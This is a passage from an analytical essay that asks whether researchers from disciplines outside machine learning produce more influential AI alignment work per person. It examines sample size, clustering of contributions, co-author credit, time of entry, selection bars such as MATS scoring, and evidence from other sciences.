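In this formula, *p* is the share of contributions that the group would make if the true ratio were *R*. Suppose outsiders are 25% of the field and contribute at twice the rate of everyone else. They would make 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.75) = 40% of the contributions, so *n* = 7.85 ÷ (0.48 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 68. If the true ratio were 1.5, their share would be a third, and the comparison would need about 215 contributions.

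| Group's share of the field | To detect a ratio of 1.5 | To detect a ratio of 2 | To detect a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 215 | 68 | 26 |
| 10% | 390 | 110 | 35 |
| 5% | 704 | 190 | 55 |

These figures are approximate. *Effects of Ataxia-Telangiectasia Mutated Variants on Radionecrosis and Local Control*, a medical study of damage from radiation treatment, used a formula of the same form, but with the group's share of patients instead of its expected share of events. With that version, the number of contributions required would rise from 68 to 87, and from 215 to 255.

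With only 40 contributions, a group that makes up a quarter of the field would need a true ratio of about 2.4 to have a good chance of standing out. A compiler could lengthen the tally to 215 by including less influential work, but this would compare disciplines on how often they write useful papers, rather than on how often they produce the few ideas that change the field. A discipline might be better than others at one and not the other.

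### When one person has several of the ideas

The calculations so far assume that the 40 contributions are independent, but they aren't if the same people made several of them, as is usually the case in science.

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted how many publications or contributions each of several thousand chemists and physicists had made. His result, now known as Lotka's law, is that the number of people who make *n* contributions is about 1/*n*² of the number who make one (Coile, 1977, *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*). The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, so about 61% of contributors (1 ÷ 1.64) make a single contribution, 15% make two and 7% make three, while a very few make dozens.

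Lotka's physics data are the closest thing to a tally of influential work, because they came from a historical table of outstanding contributions up to 1900. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, report that the table credited 1,325 physicists with 3,398 contributions, 48 of them to one person. They also found that Lotka fitted his inverse square law only after cutting off the physics data at 17 contributions per person, which removed 13% of the contributions. The formula is thus least reliable for the most prolific people, and Lotka himself noticed that there were more of them than it predicts, which makes the problem for a tally worse.

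Suppose one physicist made 8 of the physicists' 10 contributions and two other physicists made one each. If physicists are 10% of the field, the rate ratio is still 3.0. Without that one person, 99 physicists made 2 contributions and the other 900 people made 30, so the ratio is 0.6. The physicists' apparent lead comes from one person, and it would be a mistake to credit physics with it, since that person might have done as well with a degree in chemistry.

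Clustering also makes the confidence intervals too narrow. *Ways of measuring rates of recurrent events* (Glynn and Buring, 1996) discusses a classic study of 414 machinists who had 200 accidents between them in three months. If all the machinists had been equally accident-prone, the variance in accidents per person would have been about equal to the average, 0.48. It was 1.01, because some had accidents much more often than others.

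If alignment contributions were clustered to the same degree, the standard error would be about 1.4 times as large. The interval for physicists at 10% of the field would then run from roughly 1 to 8, and detecting a ratio of 2 in the 25% case would take about 140 contributions instead of 68. Influential ideas are probably more clustered than accidents at work, so these corrections may be too small.

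A simple remedy is to count people with at least one contribution. In the example, there are 3 such physicists. If the other 30 contributions came from 20 people, then 3.0% of physicists and 2.2% of everyone else made at least one, a ratio of 1.35. The 95% interval for this ratio, based on 23 people, is about 0.3 to 4.6. A compiler who uses person-years should count each person's time only up to their first contribution, because later contributions can't change the count.

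Counting each person once discards information, as Glynn and Buring show with hospital admissions. In 1989 Boston had 0.35 admissions per elderly resident and New Haven had 0.20, so Boston's rate was 1.75 times as high. But the share of elderly residents with at least one admission was 22% in Boston and 15% in New Haven, only 1.47 times as high. Much of the difference in admission rates arose because Boston readmitted the same patients more often, and this is partly lost when each person is counted once.

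If training in physics helped people produce several good ideas each, counting only the people who contributed would miss part of the benefit, so it is worth calculating the ratio with a count of contributions as well. When the two results differ widely, the compiler should say which individuals account for the gap, so that readers can judge whether those people's discipline had much to do with their success.

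### Who decides what goes on the list?

The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the tally. Replacing four of the other researchers' contributions with four more by physicists would raise the physicists' total to 14 and the ratio from 3.0 to 4.8. The opposite swap would lower the ratio to 1.6. Two well-informed people could easily disagree about four of the 40 items, and someone who set out to praise outsiders would naturally think of outsiders' ideas first.

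IARC notes that even for a well-known disease, it is seldom easy to say what counts as a case, so researchers have to choose a definition. With cancers of paired organs such as the kidneys, they must decide whether to count patients or organs. Someone compiling alignment ideas faces a similar choice when a researcher introduces an idea in a book and develops it in three papers, which could count as one contribution or four.

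The choice of sources also affects the count. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints from their collection of safety and ethics papers, partly because preprints have not been peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting the same work twice. Those are good reasons in a study of co-authorship, but a tally of conference papers alone would omit *Superintelligence* and every influential forum post, and so would probably undercount philosophers' contributions.

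The compiler can limit their own influence by writing the rule for inclusion before looking up anyone's background. They can also ask several experts from different parts of the field to rate a long list of ideas with the authors' names removed. The experts would recognise many of the authors anyway, but nobody could adjust the list after seeing the result.

### Splitting the credit between co-authors

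A list of outsiders' successes tends to credit a paper to physics if a physicist co-wrote it. This was a minor problem when scientists mostly worked alone, but AI researchers rarely do. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that papers on the web and information retrieval, the most collaborative of five AI subfields, had an average of 3.1 authors in 2000–2004 and 5.1 in 2020–2024. The average also rose in each of the other four subfields.

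Suppose that physicists alone wrote 4 of the 10 contributions credited to them, and that each of the other 6 had three authors, only one of them a physicist. There are at least three ways to count these papers:

| Rule | Credit to physicists | Credit to others | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any paper with a physicist belongs to physics | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Each group gets full credit for every paper it took part in | 10 | 36 | 2.5 |
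| Each author gets an equal fraction of the paper | 6 | 34 | 1.6 |

Bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, call the second rule full counting and the third fractional counting. According to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), full counting arguably measures participation, while fractional counting measures contribution. Under full counting, the groups' credits here add up to 46, although there are only 40 papers. The two-share formula therefore gives the wrong answer if *p* is 10 ÷ 40, and the compiler should instead divide each group's credit by its headcount.

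The choice of counting method can change rankings. *India's rank and global share in scientific research* (2020) reports that India came fifth in the world by full counting and third by fractional counting, because its researchers wrote fewer papers with foreign co-authors than researchers in some other countries did.

Full counting, which gives every author a full point, is especially risky when a few papers have very long author lists. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (2016) looked at which universities published together and found that 0.05% of the papers accounted for 62% of the links between universities under full counting, but 4% under fractional counting. One company paper with 50 authors could likewise outweigh everything else on the list if every author got a full point.

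An obvious flaw of fractional counting is that it gives co-authors equal credit, though they seldom contribute equally. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) acknowledges this but notes that full counting also gives every co-author the same weight, and it favors fractional counting for many purposes. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) identified 32 counting methods, 21 of which give authors unequal shares. Most of the 21 base the shares on each author's position in the author list, and the rest use other characteristics, such as how many publications an author has.

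Author order is a poor guide to credit when co-authors come from different disciplines. Shen and Barabási (2014) point out in *Collective credit allocation in science* that biologists typically give most of the credit to the first and last authors, while experimental particle physicists list everyone alphabetically. Shen and Barabási instead estimate each author's share from the other papers that scientists cite alongside the paper. Their method gave the most credit to the laureates on 51 of 63 Nobel-winning papers with several authors.

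Shen and Barabási's method would be unfair to newcomers, because it favours co-authors who have written other well-known work on the same topic. In one of their illustrations, an author with several such papers gets 75% of the credit for a joint paper, and a co-author with no others gets 25%. A biologist who brought a new idea to alignment, wrote one paper about it with an established researcher and then went back to biology would probably get the smaller share, even if the idea was entirely the biologist's. For a list of 40 contributions, it would be better to ask the co-authors who did what, and to split the credit equally when they disagree or don't answer.

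### The delay between joining and having influence

A person who enters alignment today may take years to produce an influential idea, and other researchers may take several more to recognise it. A current count of influential ideas therefore reflects the people who worked in the field years ago, while the current headcount includes many who have barely started.

Suppose that physicists were 20% of the field when people did the work in the tally, but are 10% today because most recent recruits came from machine learning. Today's share gives a rate ratio of 3.0. The earlier share gives (0.25 ÷ 0.75) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.3, so using today's share more than doubles the ratio. If physicists' share had grown instead, using today's share would make them look less productive than they were.

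Horváth and colleagues had the same problem on a scale of weeks. Because immunity takes time to develop, they compared each week's infections with the share of people vaccinated two weeks earlier. They also reported no results for the first months of 2021, when vaccination was spreading so fast that a small error in the delay would have had a large effect. Alignment is also growing fast, and nobody knows the right delay to within a year or two.

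Using person-years helps, as long as the contributions and the person-years cover the same period. For example, a compiler could take contributions published by the end of 2022, judge how influential they are today, and divide them by the person-years each group had worked by the end of 2022. This leaves out recent ideas, but it also leaves out recent recruits who have not had time to produce any.

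With start dates for everyone, the compiler could also compare physicists with other people who entered in the same year. Forty contributions spread over ten years of entry would leave only four per year, far too few to compare each year separately. Statistical methods can average the comparisons across all ten years and still use every contribution, but the result would be no more precise than the intervals above.

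## If outsiders had the higher rate, would that show that they are better?

Suppose a careful count found that outsiders make twice as many influential contributions per person as machine-learning researchers, with a confidence interval for the ratio that excludes 1. This would support the claim that outsiders in the field produce more each, but not that their training is the reason or that recruiting more of them would help. Showing that training is the reason would require comparing outsiders with machine-learning researchers who are otherwise similar, for example in ability and time of entry. Showing that recruiting more outsiders would help would require knowing how good the next ones would be and who would otherwise get their places.

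A student choosing between doctorates in physics and machine learning needs to know whether training in physics makes people better at alignment. A funder filling places needs to know only whether the next physicist would do better than whoever else would take the place, and not whether physics departments produce able people or just attract them.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth argues for recruiting people at about the level of a physics postdoc, and the argument involves all three ideas. Wentworth, who has only an undergraduate degree, thinks the level of "smarts and skills" matters, not the degree itself. After some attempts to train people, Wentworth concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. But ability and study are hard to tell apart in a physics postdoc, who has already competed for a doctoral place and then for a research job. Physicists might do well because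 physics taught them something useful, or because physics departments had already turned weaker people away.

### When outsiders face a higher bar

Alignment organisations then select people again, and they may demand more of outsiders. Suppose 1,000 physicists and 1,000 machine-learning specialists apply for jobs, and the two groups are equally good. In each group, 100 applicants are strong and would make 0.20 contributions each on average, 300 are middling and would make 0.10, and 600 are weak and would make 0.02. Employers hire the strong and middling machine-learning specialists but only the strong physicists, because they consider physicists a risk.

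The 100 physicists make 20 contributions, or 0.20 each, and the 400 machine-learning specialists make 50, or 0.125 each. The physicists' rate is 1.6 times as high, although training in physics adds nothing. Outsiders may also hold themselves to a higher standard before changing fields. A physicist with a secure job gives up a lot by moving, so perhaps only the most confident do it.

A group's higher average does not prove that it faced a higher bar. Researchers have often looked for discrimination by assuming that it does. If borrowers from one group repay their loans more often, they infer that the bank was probably stricter with that group. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) shows how this inference can fail. In its example, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but 71% of borrowers in one group repay and only 64%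 in the other, because more of the first group are far above the cutoff. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found the same problem in practice, using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

Gaebler and Goel solve this problem by also comparing acceptance rates. They prove that a group with both a lower acceptance rate and a higher success rate faced a higher bar, provided that the group's share of applicants only rises, or only falls, from the least to the most promising applicants. In the example above, employers hired 10% of the physicists and 40% of the machine-learning specialists, and the physicists did better, so the test correctly shows that physicists faced a higher bar.

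The condition held approximately in Gaebler and Goel's data on lending, law schools, bail and policing. It can fail when one group is easier to judge than the other. In an example they give, a bank uses the same 50% cutoff for everyone. It lends to 38% of one group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. It lends to 50% of the other group, and 62% of those borrowers repay. The test would wrongly indicate that the bank was stricter with the first group. The test might also mislead in alignment, because reviewers who know machine learning can probably tell strong machine-learning applicants from weak ones more easily than they can tell strong physicists from weak ones.

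### The scoring described for MATS

MATS may have used a higher bar of this kind in 2026. *Are the composite weights right?*, an analysis on the unsigned website about MATS applications, describes how the programme scored applicants for empirical research in its summer cohort. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. But the programme first multiplied the research skills score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams (research groups), by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant.

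The total ran from 0 to 4, according to *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* on the same website. If the cutoff were 2.5 (an invented number), an applicant who scored 3 for both technical execution and soft skills would need 2.0 for research skills if their experience was directly relevant, about 2.4 if it was adjacent, and 3.3 if it was distant.

MATS's own pages support only part of this account. MATS's *Summer 2026* confirms the cohort's size and that the application has several stages, and MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates have research or competency "relevant to their chosen stream". Neither page mentions multipliers. The website's overview is also dated 10 May 2026 but says the cohort has just started, whereas MATS gives June as the starting month. The multipliers are therefore better treated as an example of how a selection rule could hold outsiders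 to a higher standard than as an established fact about MATS.

Even if the account is accurate, the multipliers depend on relevant experience, not degree subject. A physicist who has published on neural networks could get 1.0, and a computer scientist who has worked only on databases could get 0.60. Outsiders would probably face a higher bar on average, but some would not.

The designers chose the multipliers by judgement, and the analysis later found that changing them would hardly improve predictions of which applicants the mentors ranked for a place. This doesn't show that the discount picks better researchers, because mentors may also prefer familiar experience, and the analysis didn't measure what applicants later produced. It also found that the scoring may have undervalued mathematicians. Raising the weight on mathematics from 7% of the total to about 23%, and cutting the weight on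 machine-learning engineering from 17.5% to zero, would have predicted the mentors' choices better. These new weights are rough, since mentors ranked only 65 of the 480 applicants in the analysis.

How much a higher bar matters depends on how well applications predict performance. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three earlier cohorts. Everyone rated had been admitted, so their applications differed less than those of the whole pool, which makes prediction look weaker than it is. But each figure comes from fewer than 70 people, and a statistical model with several variables can fit a group that small partly by luck. If the true figures are about this low, a higher bar would make the outsiders who get in only somewhat stronger.

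### When outsiders arrived first

Time of entry can even reverse a comparison. Suppose that 60 outsiders and 20 machine-learning researchers enter alignment in its early years, and that another 40 outsiders and 180 machine-learning researchers enter later. Their contributions, again invented, are:

| Time of entry | Contributions per outsider | Contributions per machine-learning researcher |
|---|---|---|
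| Early | 12 ÷ 60 = 0.20 | 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 |
| Later | 2 ÷ 40 = 0.05 | 12 ÷ 180 = 0.067 |
| Both periods | 14 ÷ 100 = 0.14 | 17 ÷ 200 = 0.085 |

Machine-learning researchers have the higher rate in each period, but outsiders have the higher rate overall because early entrants in both groups made far more contributions per person, and 60% of outsiders entered early, compared with 10% of machine-learning researchers. If only 10% of outsiders had entered early and their rate in each period had stayed the same, their overall rate would have been 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.065, below the machine-learning researchers' 0.085.

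Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of patients died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. Italy's patients were older on average.

The dates in the invented example are plausible for alignment. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Many machine-learning researchers therefore had little reason to enter it early, while Bostrom and other outsiders were already writing about it.

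Early entrants may also have become influential more easily. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, studied 2,407 papers on the theory of networks, a topic that physicists took up in the late 1990s. The first 10% received 101 citations each on average, and the next 10% only 26. Newman's explanation is that the first papers on a topic have few competitors, and later authors tend to cite papers that others already cite. An early paper can therefore keep its lead almost regardless of its content.

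Newman found no such effect for papers on adult neural stem cells, probably because those papers belonged to an older and larger field. Alignment could resemble either case. It began largely outside machine learning, but many of its newer papers cite mainstream machine-learning research.

A compiler who judges influence by citations can correct for this by comparing each paper with others published at about the same time. When Newman did so, a 2006 paper with 63 citations ranked slightly above the collection's most-cited paper, which had 2,623.

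A similar correction removed a citation gap between male and female physicists. In *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations*, Kong, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2021) searched more than half a million articles for pairs of similar papers, one led by a man and one by a woman. The men's papers had significantly more citations in five of ten subfields. When Kong and colleagues kept only pairs published within three years of each other, none of the differences was significant. This may be partly because fewer pairs were left, which makes any difference harder to detect.

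### Should the comparison always be split by time of entry?

Splitting the figures by period is right if the period affected both who entered the field and how easy it was to contribute. But if philosophical training helped people notice the alignment problem years before machine-learning researchers did, early entry would be one of the ways that training helped, and comparing only people who entered at the same time would leave that benefit out.

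The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction with birth-control pills. The pills can cause blood clots directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which also causes clots. Comparing pregnant women only with other pregnant women, and the rest only with each other, would miss part of the pills' overall effect, because it leaves out the clots they prevent by preventing pregnancy. An analyst can't tell from the numbers which situation applies without knowing what caused what.

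For alignment, the answer is probably some of each. Bostrom's training may well have helped him see the problem early, but many machine-learning researchers stayed away because their colleagues looked down on the subject, so their absence is little evidence of what they could have contributed. In any case, a philosopher who joins now is too late to be early, so someone deciding whom to recruit should give more weight to how outsiders and machine-learning researchers compare among recent entrants, although there will be few contributions to compare.

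### Subfield, seniority and people who left

Disciplines are spread unevenly across alignment's subfields. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's 2026 applicants, found that skill in mathematics was by far the best predictor of whether interpretability mentors would rank someone, while software engineering and soft skills mattered most for AI control. On MATS's page, an agent-foundations mentor describes a good fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". If interpretability produced more of the ideas in a tally than control did, mathematicians would have a high rate even if they did no better than their colleagues in either subfield.

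Comparing people within a subfield would correct for this, but it could also hide a real advantage, because some people may be able to work in a productive subfield only because of their mathematical training. A comparison within interpretability, for example, would show whether mathematicians do better than others on the same kind of problem, but not whether their training helped them enter the subfield.

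Seniority is also awkward to compare, because it can mean years in research or years in alignment. A physicist who spent ten years in physics and two in alignment has twelve years' experience by the first measure and two by the second. If an analyst matches researchers by years in alignment, this physicist might be compared with a machine-learning graduate who has far less practice at research. If the analyst matches them by total years in research, the physicist might be compared with a machine-learning researcher who has spent ten of those twelve years in alignment and so knows the field much better. An analyst should make both comparisons. If physicists do better only in the first, their advantage may come from general research experience, which a senior biologist or machine-learning researcher would also have.

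People who stay longer also accumulate more contributions. *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines* found that men and women had nearly the same yearly output while they were active in science, and that much of the gap in their career totals arose because women left sooner. Dividing contributions by person-years corrects for this, provided that the headcount includes people who have left.

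Outsiders might leave more often if, like Wentworth's imaginary Alice, they tend to choose hard problems and give up when they get nowhere. A count of current staff would then miss more of the outsiders' failures.

### Outsiders who learned machine learning first

Many outsiders contribute only after they have learned machine learning, and a rate can't show which part of their education led to their contributions. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by an applicant who had studied mathematics and computer science and published research in mathematics and automated planning. They had no machine-learning experience on their résumé but had taught themselves about language models. MATS accepted them for autumn 2026, and they gave up a place on a machine-learning master's course to join. If they had taken the master's first, they would probably count as an insider, even with the same abilities.

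To separate the effects, an analyst would need at least three groups: physicists who had learned machine learning, physicists who had not, and machine-learning researchers without other training. If only the physicists who had learned machine learning did unusually well, that would favor recruiting physicists and teaching them, and the time needed to recruit them would include the months they spent learning. Even then, they might have done well because the most determined physicists were the ones who chose to retrain.

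### The average outsider and the next one

A funder can infer little about the next applicant from a group's high average. The table extends the earlier example of 1,000 applicants from each discipline. In its second and third rows, the physics applicants are better as a group, with 300 strong, 100 middling and 600 weak. The last two columns assume that employers always take the best applicant still available.

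| Situation | Average physicist hired | Average machine-learning specialist hired | Next physicist | Next machine-learning specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good applicants, higher bar for physicists | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Better physics applicants, same bar for both | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Better physics applicants, but employers turned away 100 middling machine-learning specialists | 0.175 | 0.133 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

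The average physicist does better than the average machine-learning specialist in every row, but the next physicist hired would do better in the first row, equally well in the second, and worse in the third. A higher bar for physicists therefore weakens the claim that training in physics makes people better, but strengthens the case for recruiting more physicists, because employers have been turning good ones away.

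To learn about the next recruit, a programme could admit some people who narrowly missed the cutoff and compare them with people who narrowly cleared it. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, from the same website, makes a similar comparison. MATS let 14 applicants through to the final stage because of their results on a coding test, although their overall scores had not qualified them. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced normally.

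The analysis concludes that the exception added clear value, but its comparison group looks wrong. The 14 people in that group had an average score of 0.06, while the applicants MATS had rejected averaged 1.78. They can't have narrowly cleared a cutoff based on that score, so they must have advanced for some other reason or had faulty data. The 14 exceptions averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone at the final stage. The method would still be good for comparing disciplines if the programme recorded what people had studied and followed their work for several years.

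The value of the next outsider also depends on how many people from the same discipline are already in the field. The first evolutionary biologist may bring ideas that nobody else has, and the fiftieth will probably bring fewer. But Wentworth expects physicists to do better in a community of their own, mostly separate from the present field, which would require a fair number of them. If so, adding one physicist to an existing team would be a poor test of what recruiting fifty would achieve.

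### What a list can show without a rate

Someone who lists outsiders' successes could fairly reply that the list was only meant to show that outsiders can contribute. Joseph Bloom, whose degrees are in computational biology and statistics, now leads the model transparency team at UK AISI, according to MATS's home page. A few careers like his are enough to refute the claim that only people trained in machine learning can do useful alignment work, however many other outsiders tried and failed. They would also be a reason to change a hiring rule that excluded people without that training.

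These examples don't refute the weaker claim that alignment researchers need to know machine learning, since Bloom had maintained software for studying neural networks before joining UK AISI. Hardly anyone in the dispute thinks outsiders can't contribute at all. Leike and Sutskever, for instance, thought machine-learning experts would be critical, which could be true even if many philosophers succeeded.

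Another reply is that a few rare ideas may matter more than everything else, so the average number of contributions is the wrong measure. Citations are very unevenly distributed. The most-cited paper in Newman's collection had about a hundred times as many citations as the average paper in the second tenth. Suppose 100 outsiders make two contributions in total, one ordinary and one worth 50 ordinary ones, while 100 machine-learning researchers make ten ordinary ones. The outsiders' contributions would be worth about five times as much in total, despite being a fifth as numerous.

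This is a strong objection to counting all contributions equally, but the comparison still requires a headcount. If 1,000 outsiders had tried instead of 100, their contributions would be worth 0.051 per person, about half the machine-learning researchers' 0.10. Chance also matters more when the result depends on one idea. Given one such idea, the usual exact interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6.

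A funder might care only about the chance of getting at least one great idea. If one in 200 outsiders and one in 1,000 machine-learning researchers have such an idea, then funding 100 outsiders gives a 39% chance of at least one, and funding 100 machine-learning researchers gives a 10% chance. The funder would be right to choose the outsiders even if most of them published nothing. But one in 200 is itself a contribution rate, and estimating it requires counting the outsiders who never had a great idea.

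Irving's argument for trying neglected approaches doesn't depend on such an estimate, and could justify funding some people from rare disciplines even if they are less productive on average. Deciding how many to fund is harder and would depend on how quickly the new ideas ran out.

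## What did other sciences find when they counted both outsiders and insiders?

Studies comparing outsiders with insiders in several other sciences have found different results. In contests to solve industrial research problems, entrants whose expertise lay further from the problem seem to have won slightly more often. Scientists who moved away from their earlier topics wrote papers with less impact. In some subfields, newcomers' papers did well after a leading scientist died. These groups faced different tasks, and none exactly matches someone entering alignment.

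### X-ray astronomy

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) cites sociological studies of medicine, molecular biology and protein crystallography, which found that the scientists behind major innovations tended to be marginal to the field they changed. Like a tally, this finding alone doesn't show how many marginal scientists achieved nothing.

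Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh studied X-ray astronomy in "Marginality and Innovation in Science" (1983). They wrote that marginal scientists can have "a useful ignorance of prevailing assumptions and theories" (quoted in Cattani, Ferriani and Lanza, *Deconstructing the Outsider Puzzle*, 2017). People with this ignorance may work on a problem that specialists have dismissed as impossible or uninteresting.

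Two critics replied in the same journal in 1984: Handberg, in *Response To Gieryn And Hirsh*, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton. Simonton's list of his own publications, *Abstracts 1-199*, gives the title of his reply as "Is the marginality effect all that marginal?", which suggests that he thought the effect was larger than Gieryn and Hirsh did. According to Jeppesen and Lakhani, the exchange was about how to measure marginality and how much it matters for solving scientific problems.

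A scientist can be marginal by discipline, by age or by the standing of their university, and the result can depend on which measure is used. Suppose 100 scientists work in a new field and make 10 important discoveries. The 40 who trained in another discipline make 4 of them, which matches their share of the field. The 60 who finished their doctorates recently make 8, or 0.13 each, compared with 0.05 for their older colleagues. An analyst would find no effect if "marginal" meant coming from another discipline, but 2.7 times the rate of discovery if it meant being early in a career. Someone who mixes the two measures might credit outside training with an advantage that came from youth.

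Age did affect who took up new subjects. Gieryn (1981), in *The aging of a science and its exploitation of innovation*, took a census of American astronomers, including those who never worked on the new subjects of radio and X-ray astronomy. Older astronomers were less likely to take up either subject, and most of the scientists behind the early growth of the two had recently finished their doctorates. Gieryn cites a similar pattern among the first scientists to study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Of 41 who began studying them between 1945 and 1966, 17 did so before finishing their doctorates or within three years afterwards.

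Gieryn's census has a proper denominator, but it measures entry rather than success. He noted that counting citations would help show whether younger and older astronomers differed in the quality of their work. The census also included only people who named astronomy or a closely related field as their main discipline in a 1974 directory, or who were on the American Astronomical Society's 1975 membership list. A physicist who tried X-ray astronomy in the 1960s and then went back to physics would probably be missing.

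### Problems that anyone could try to solve

Jeppesen and Lakhani had records of people who tried and failed. They studied InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to research problems, most of which their own scientists had already attempted. Companies posted 166 problems during the study, with an average prize of about $30,000. Up to 80,000 people had registered with the site, 14,659 opened the full description of at least one problem, and 993 submitted a solution. The companies' scientists judged the submissions without knowing who wrote them. They declared 49 problems solved and gave prizes to 59 people.

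Jeppesen and Lakhani asked the people who had submitted solutions whether the problem was inside or outside their field of expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside) through 4 (at the boundary) to 7 (outside). They got 320 usable answers, 39 of them from winners. The average was 2.9, so the typical entrant was closer to an insider than to an outsider.

Each step away from the entrant's own field went with a probability of winning that was 3.3 percentage points higher. (Jeppesen and Lakhani describe this as a 3.3% rise in the odds, but the coefficients of their statistical model fit percentage points of probability.)

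This estimate is less reliable than it looks. The model is meant to correct for people choosing whether to submit, but it counts only the 320 survey respondents as submitters and puts the other 673 people who sent in solutions among those who didn't. The published coefficients also give an average respondent a 58% probability of winning, although only 12% of respondents won. Both figures can be right only if most of the people who opened a problem but didn't submit a solution would have won if they had, which is hard to believe.

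Without the correction, the correlation between distance and winning is only 0.09, and chance could plausibly explain it. Even with the correction, the result stopped being statistically significant (p = 0.11) when Jeppesen and Lakhani removed 36 entries by teams. They attributed this to the smaller sample. At most, the survey is weak evidence that entrants from further away did better.

### Everyone who saw a problem, or only those who tried

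The comparison by distance covers only people who submitted a solution, because Jeppesen and Lakhani didn't survey the thousands who opened a problem and went no further. But they could estimate everyone's gender from their names. They treated being a woman as a sign of social marginality, since women have often been kept out of the core of their scientific professions. Gender has nothing to do with discipline, but these figures show how much the choice of denominator can matter:

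| | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a problem (approximate) | 2,000 | 10,800 | |
| Submitted a solution | 113 | 880 | |
| Won | 9 | 50 | |
| Winners per 100 people who submitted | 8.0 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Winners per 100 people who opened a problem | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Women who submitted solutions won 1.4 times as often as men who did. But women who opened a problem were less likely than men to submit a solution, so among everyone who opened a problem, women and men won equally often. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women may have submitted only when they were very confident of their solution.

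The ratio of 1.4 could also be luck, since there were only nine female winners and its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9. The advantage looked larger in the survey, where 22% of the women and 11% of the men had won, a ratio of 2.0. But female winners were more likely than male winners to answer the survey, and female losers were less likely to answer than male losers. Jeppesen and Lakhani tested for this kind of bias and found nothing statistically significant, but a test with nine female winners could easily miss it.

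A similar check is possible for expertise. When people registered, they ticked their scientific interests on a list of up to 60 areas. The problem's discipline was among the interests of 37% of the people who opened a problem and about 44% of those who submitted. In the survey, entrants with a matching interest were no more likely to win than other entrants. If that was true of everyone who submitted, people without a matching interest won as often per submission as people with one, but only about three-quarters as often per person who opened a problem. The measure is crude because the average person ticked about ten areas.

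So the apparent advantage of distance may apply only to outsiders who have read a problem and decided that they have something to offer. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn against extending the result to people from very distant fields, who may have chosen not to take part, and they expect success to fall again beyond some distance. In a 2012 master's thesis, *Radical and incremental solutions by marginal solvers in a broadcast search*, Sluijter looked for such a turning point in three contests on a Dutch website. Sluijter concluded that solvers can be too distant to do well, but data from two of the contests did not confirm the results.

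The contests' conditions also favoured outsiders. If a company's own chemists have failed to solve a problem, another chemist with the same methods will probably fail too, while a physicist might not. In one case, a company and the specialists it consulted could not explain a harmful effect found in its research, but a protein crystallographer explained it with methods routine in her field. Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their solutions at least partly on something they or others had already developed. Jeppesen and Lakhani add that companies may have been biased towards solutions that looked different from their own failed attempts.

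### Scientists who change topic

Most scientists who change subjects don't have a company to tell them exactly what it needs. In "The pivot penalty in research" (*Nature*, 2025), Hill and colleagues studied such moves across millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cites with those its authors had cited before. They counted a bigger difference in the mix of journals as a larger move, or "pivot". The further scientists moved, the less impact their papers had.

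In this comparison, an outsider is someone who publishes on a topic far from their own recent work, whatever they studied at university. The denominator includes published papers that hardly anyone cited, but not projects that never led to a paper. If scientists abandon a larger share of their projects on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones, the penalty per attempt is larger than the penalty per paper.

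Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when outside events, such as the Covid-19 pandemic, drew scientists into a new topic. This makes it less likely that the whole penalty arises because scientists change topic when their work is going badly and their next papers would have done poorly anyway.

*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of an earlier version of the study, praised the data but said the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also raised other possible explanations for the results, including the timing of rewards. If an unfamiliar idea takes longer to catch on, for example, an early citation count will undervalue it. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. A physicist who starts citing different physics journals has moved by this measure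 without leaving physics.

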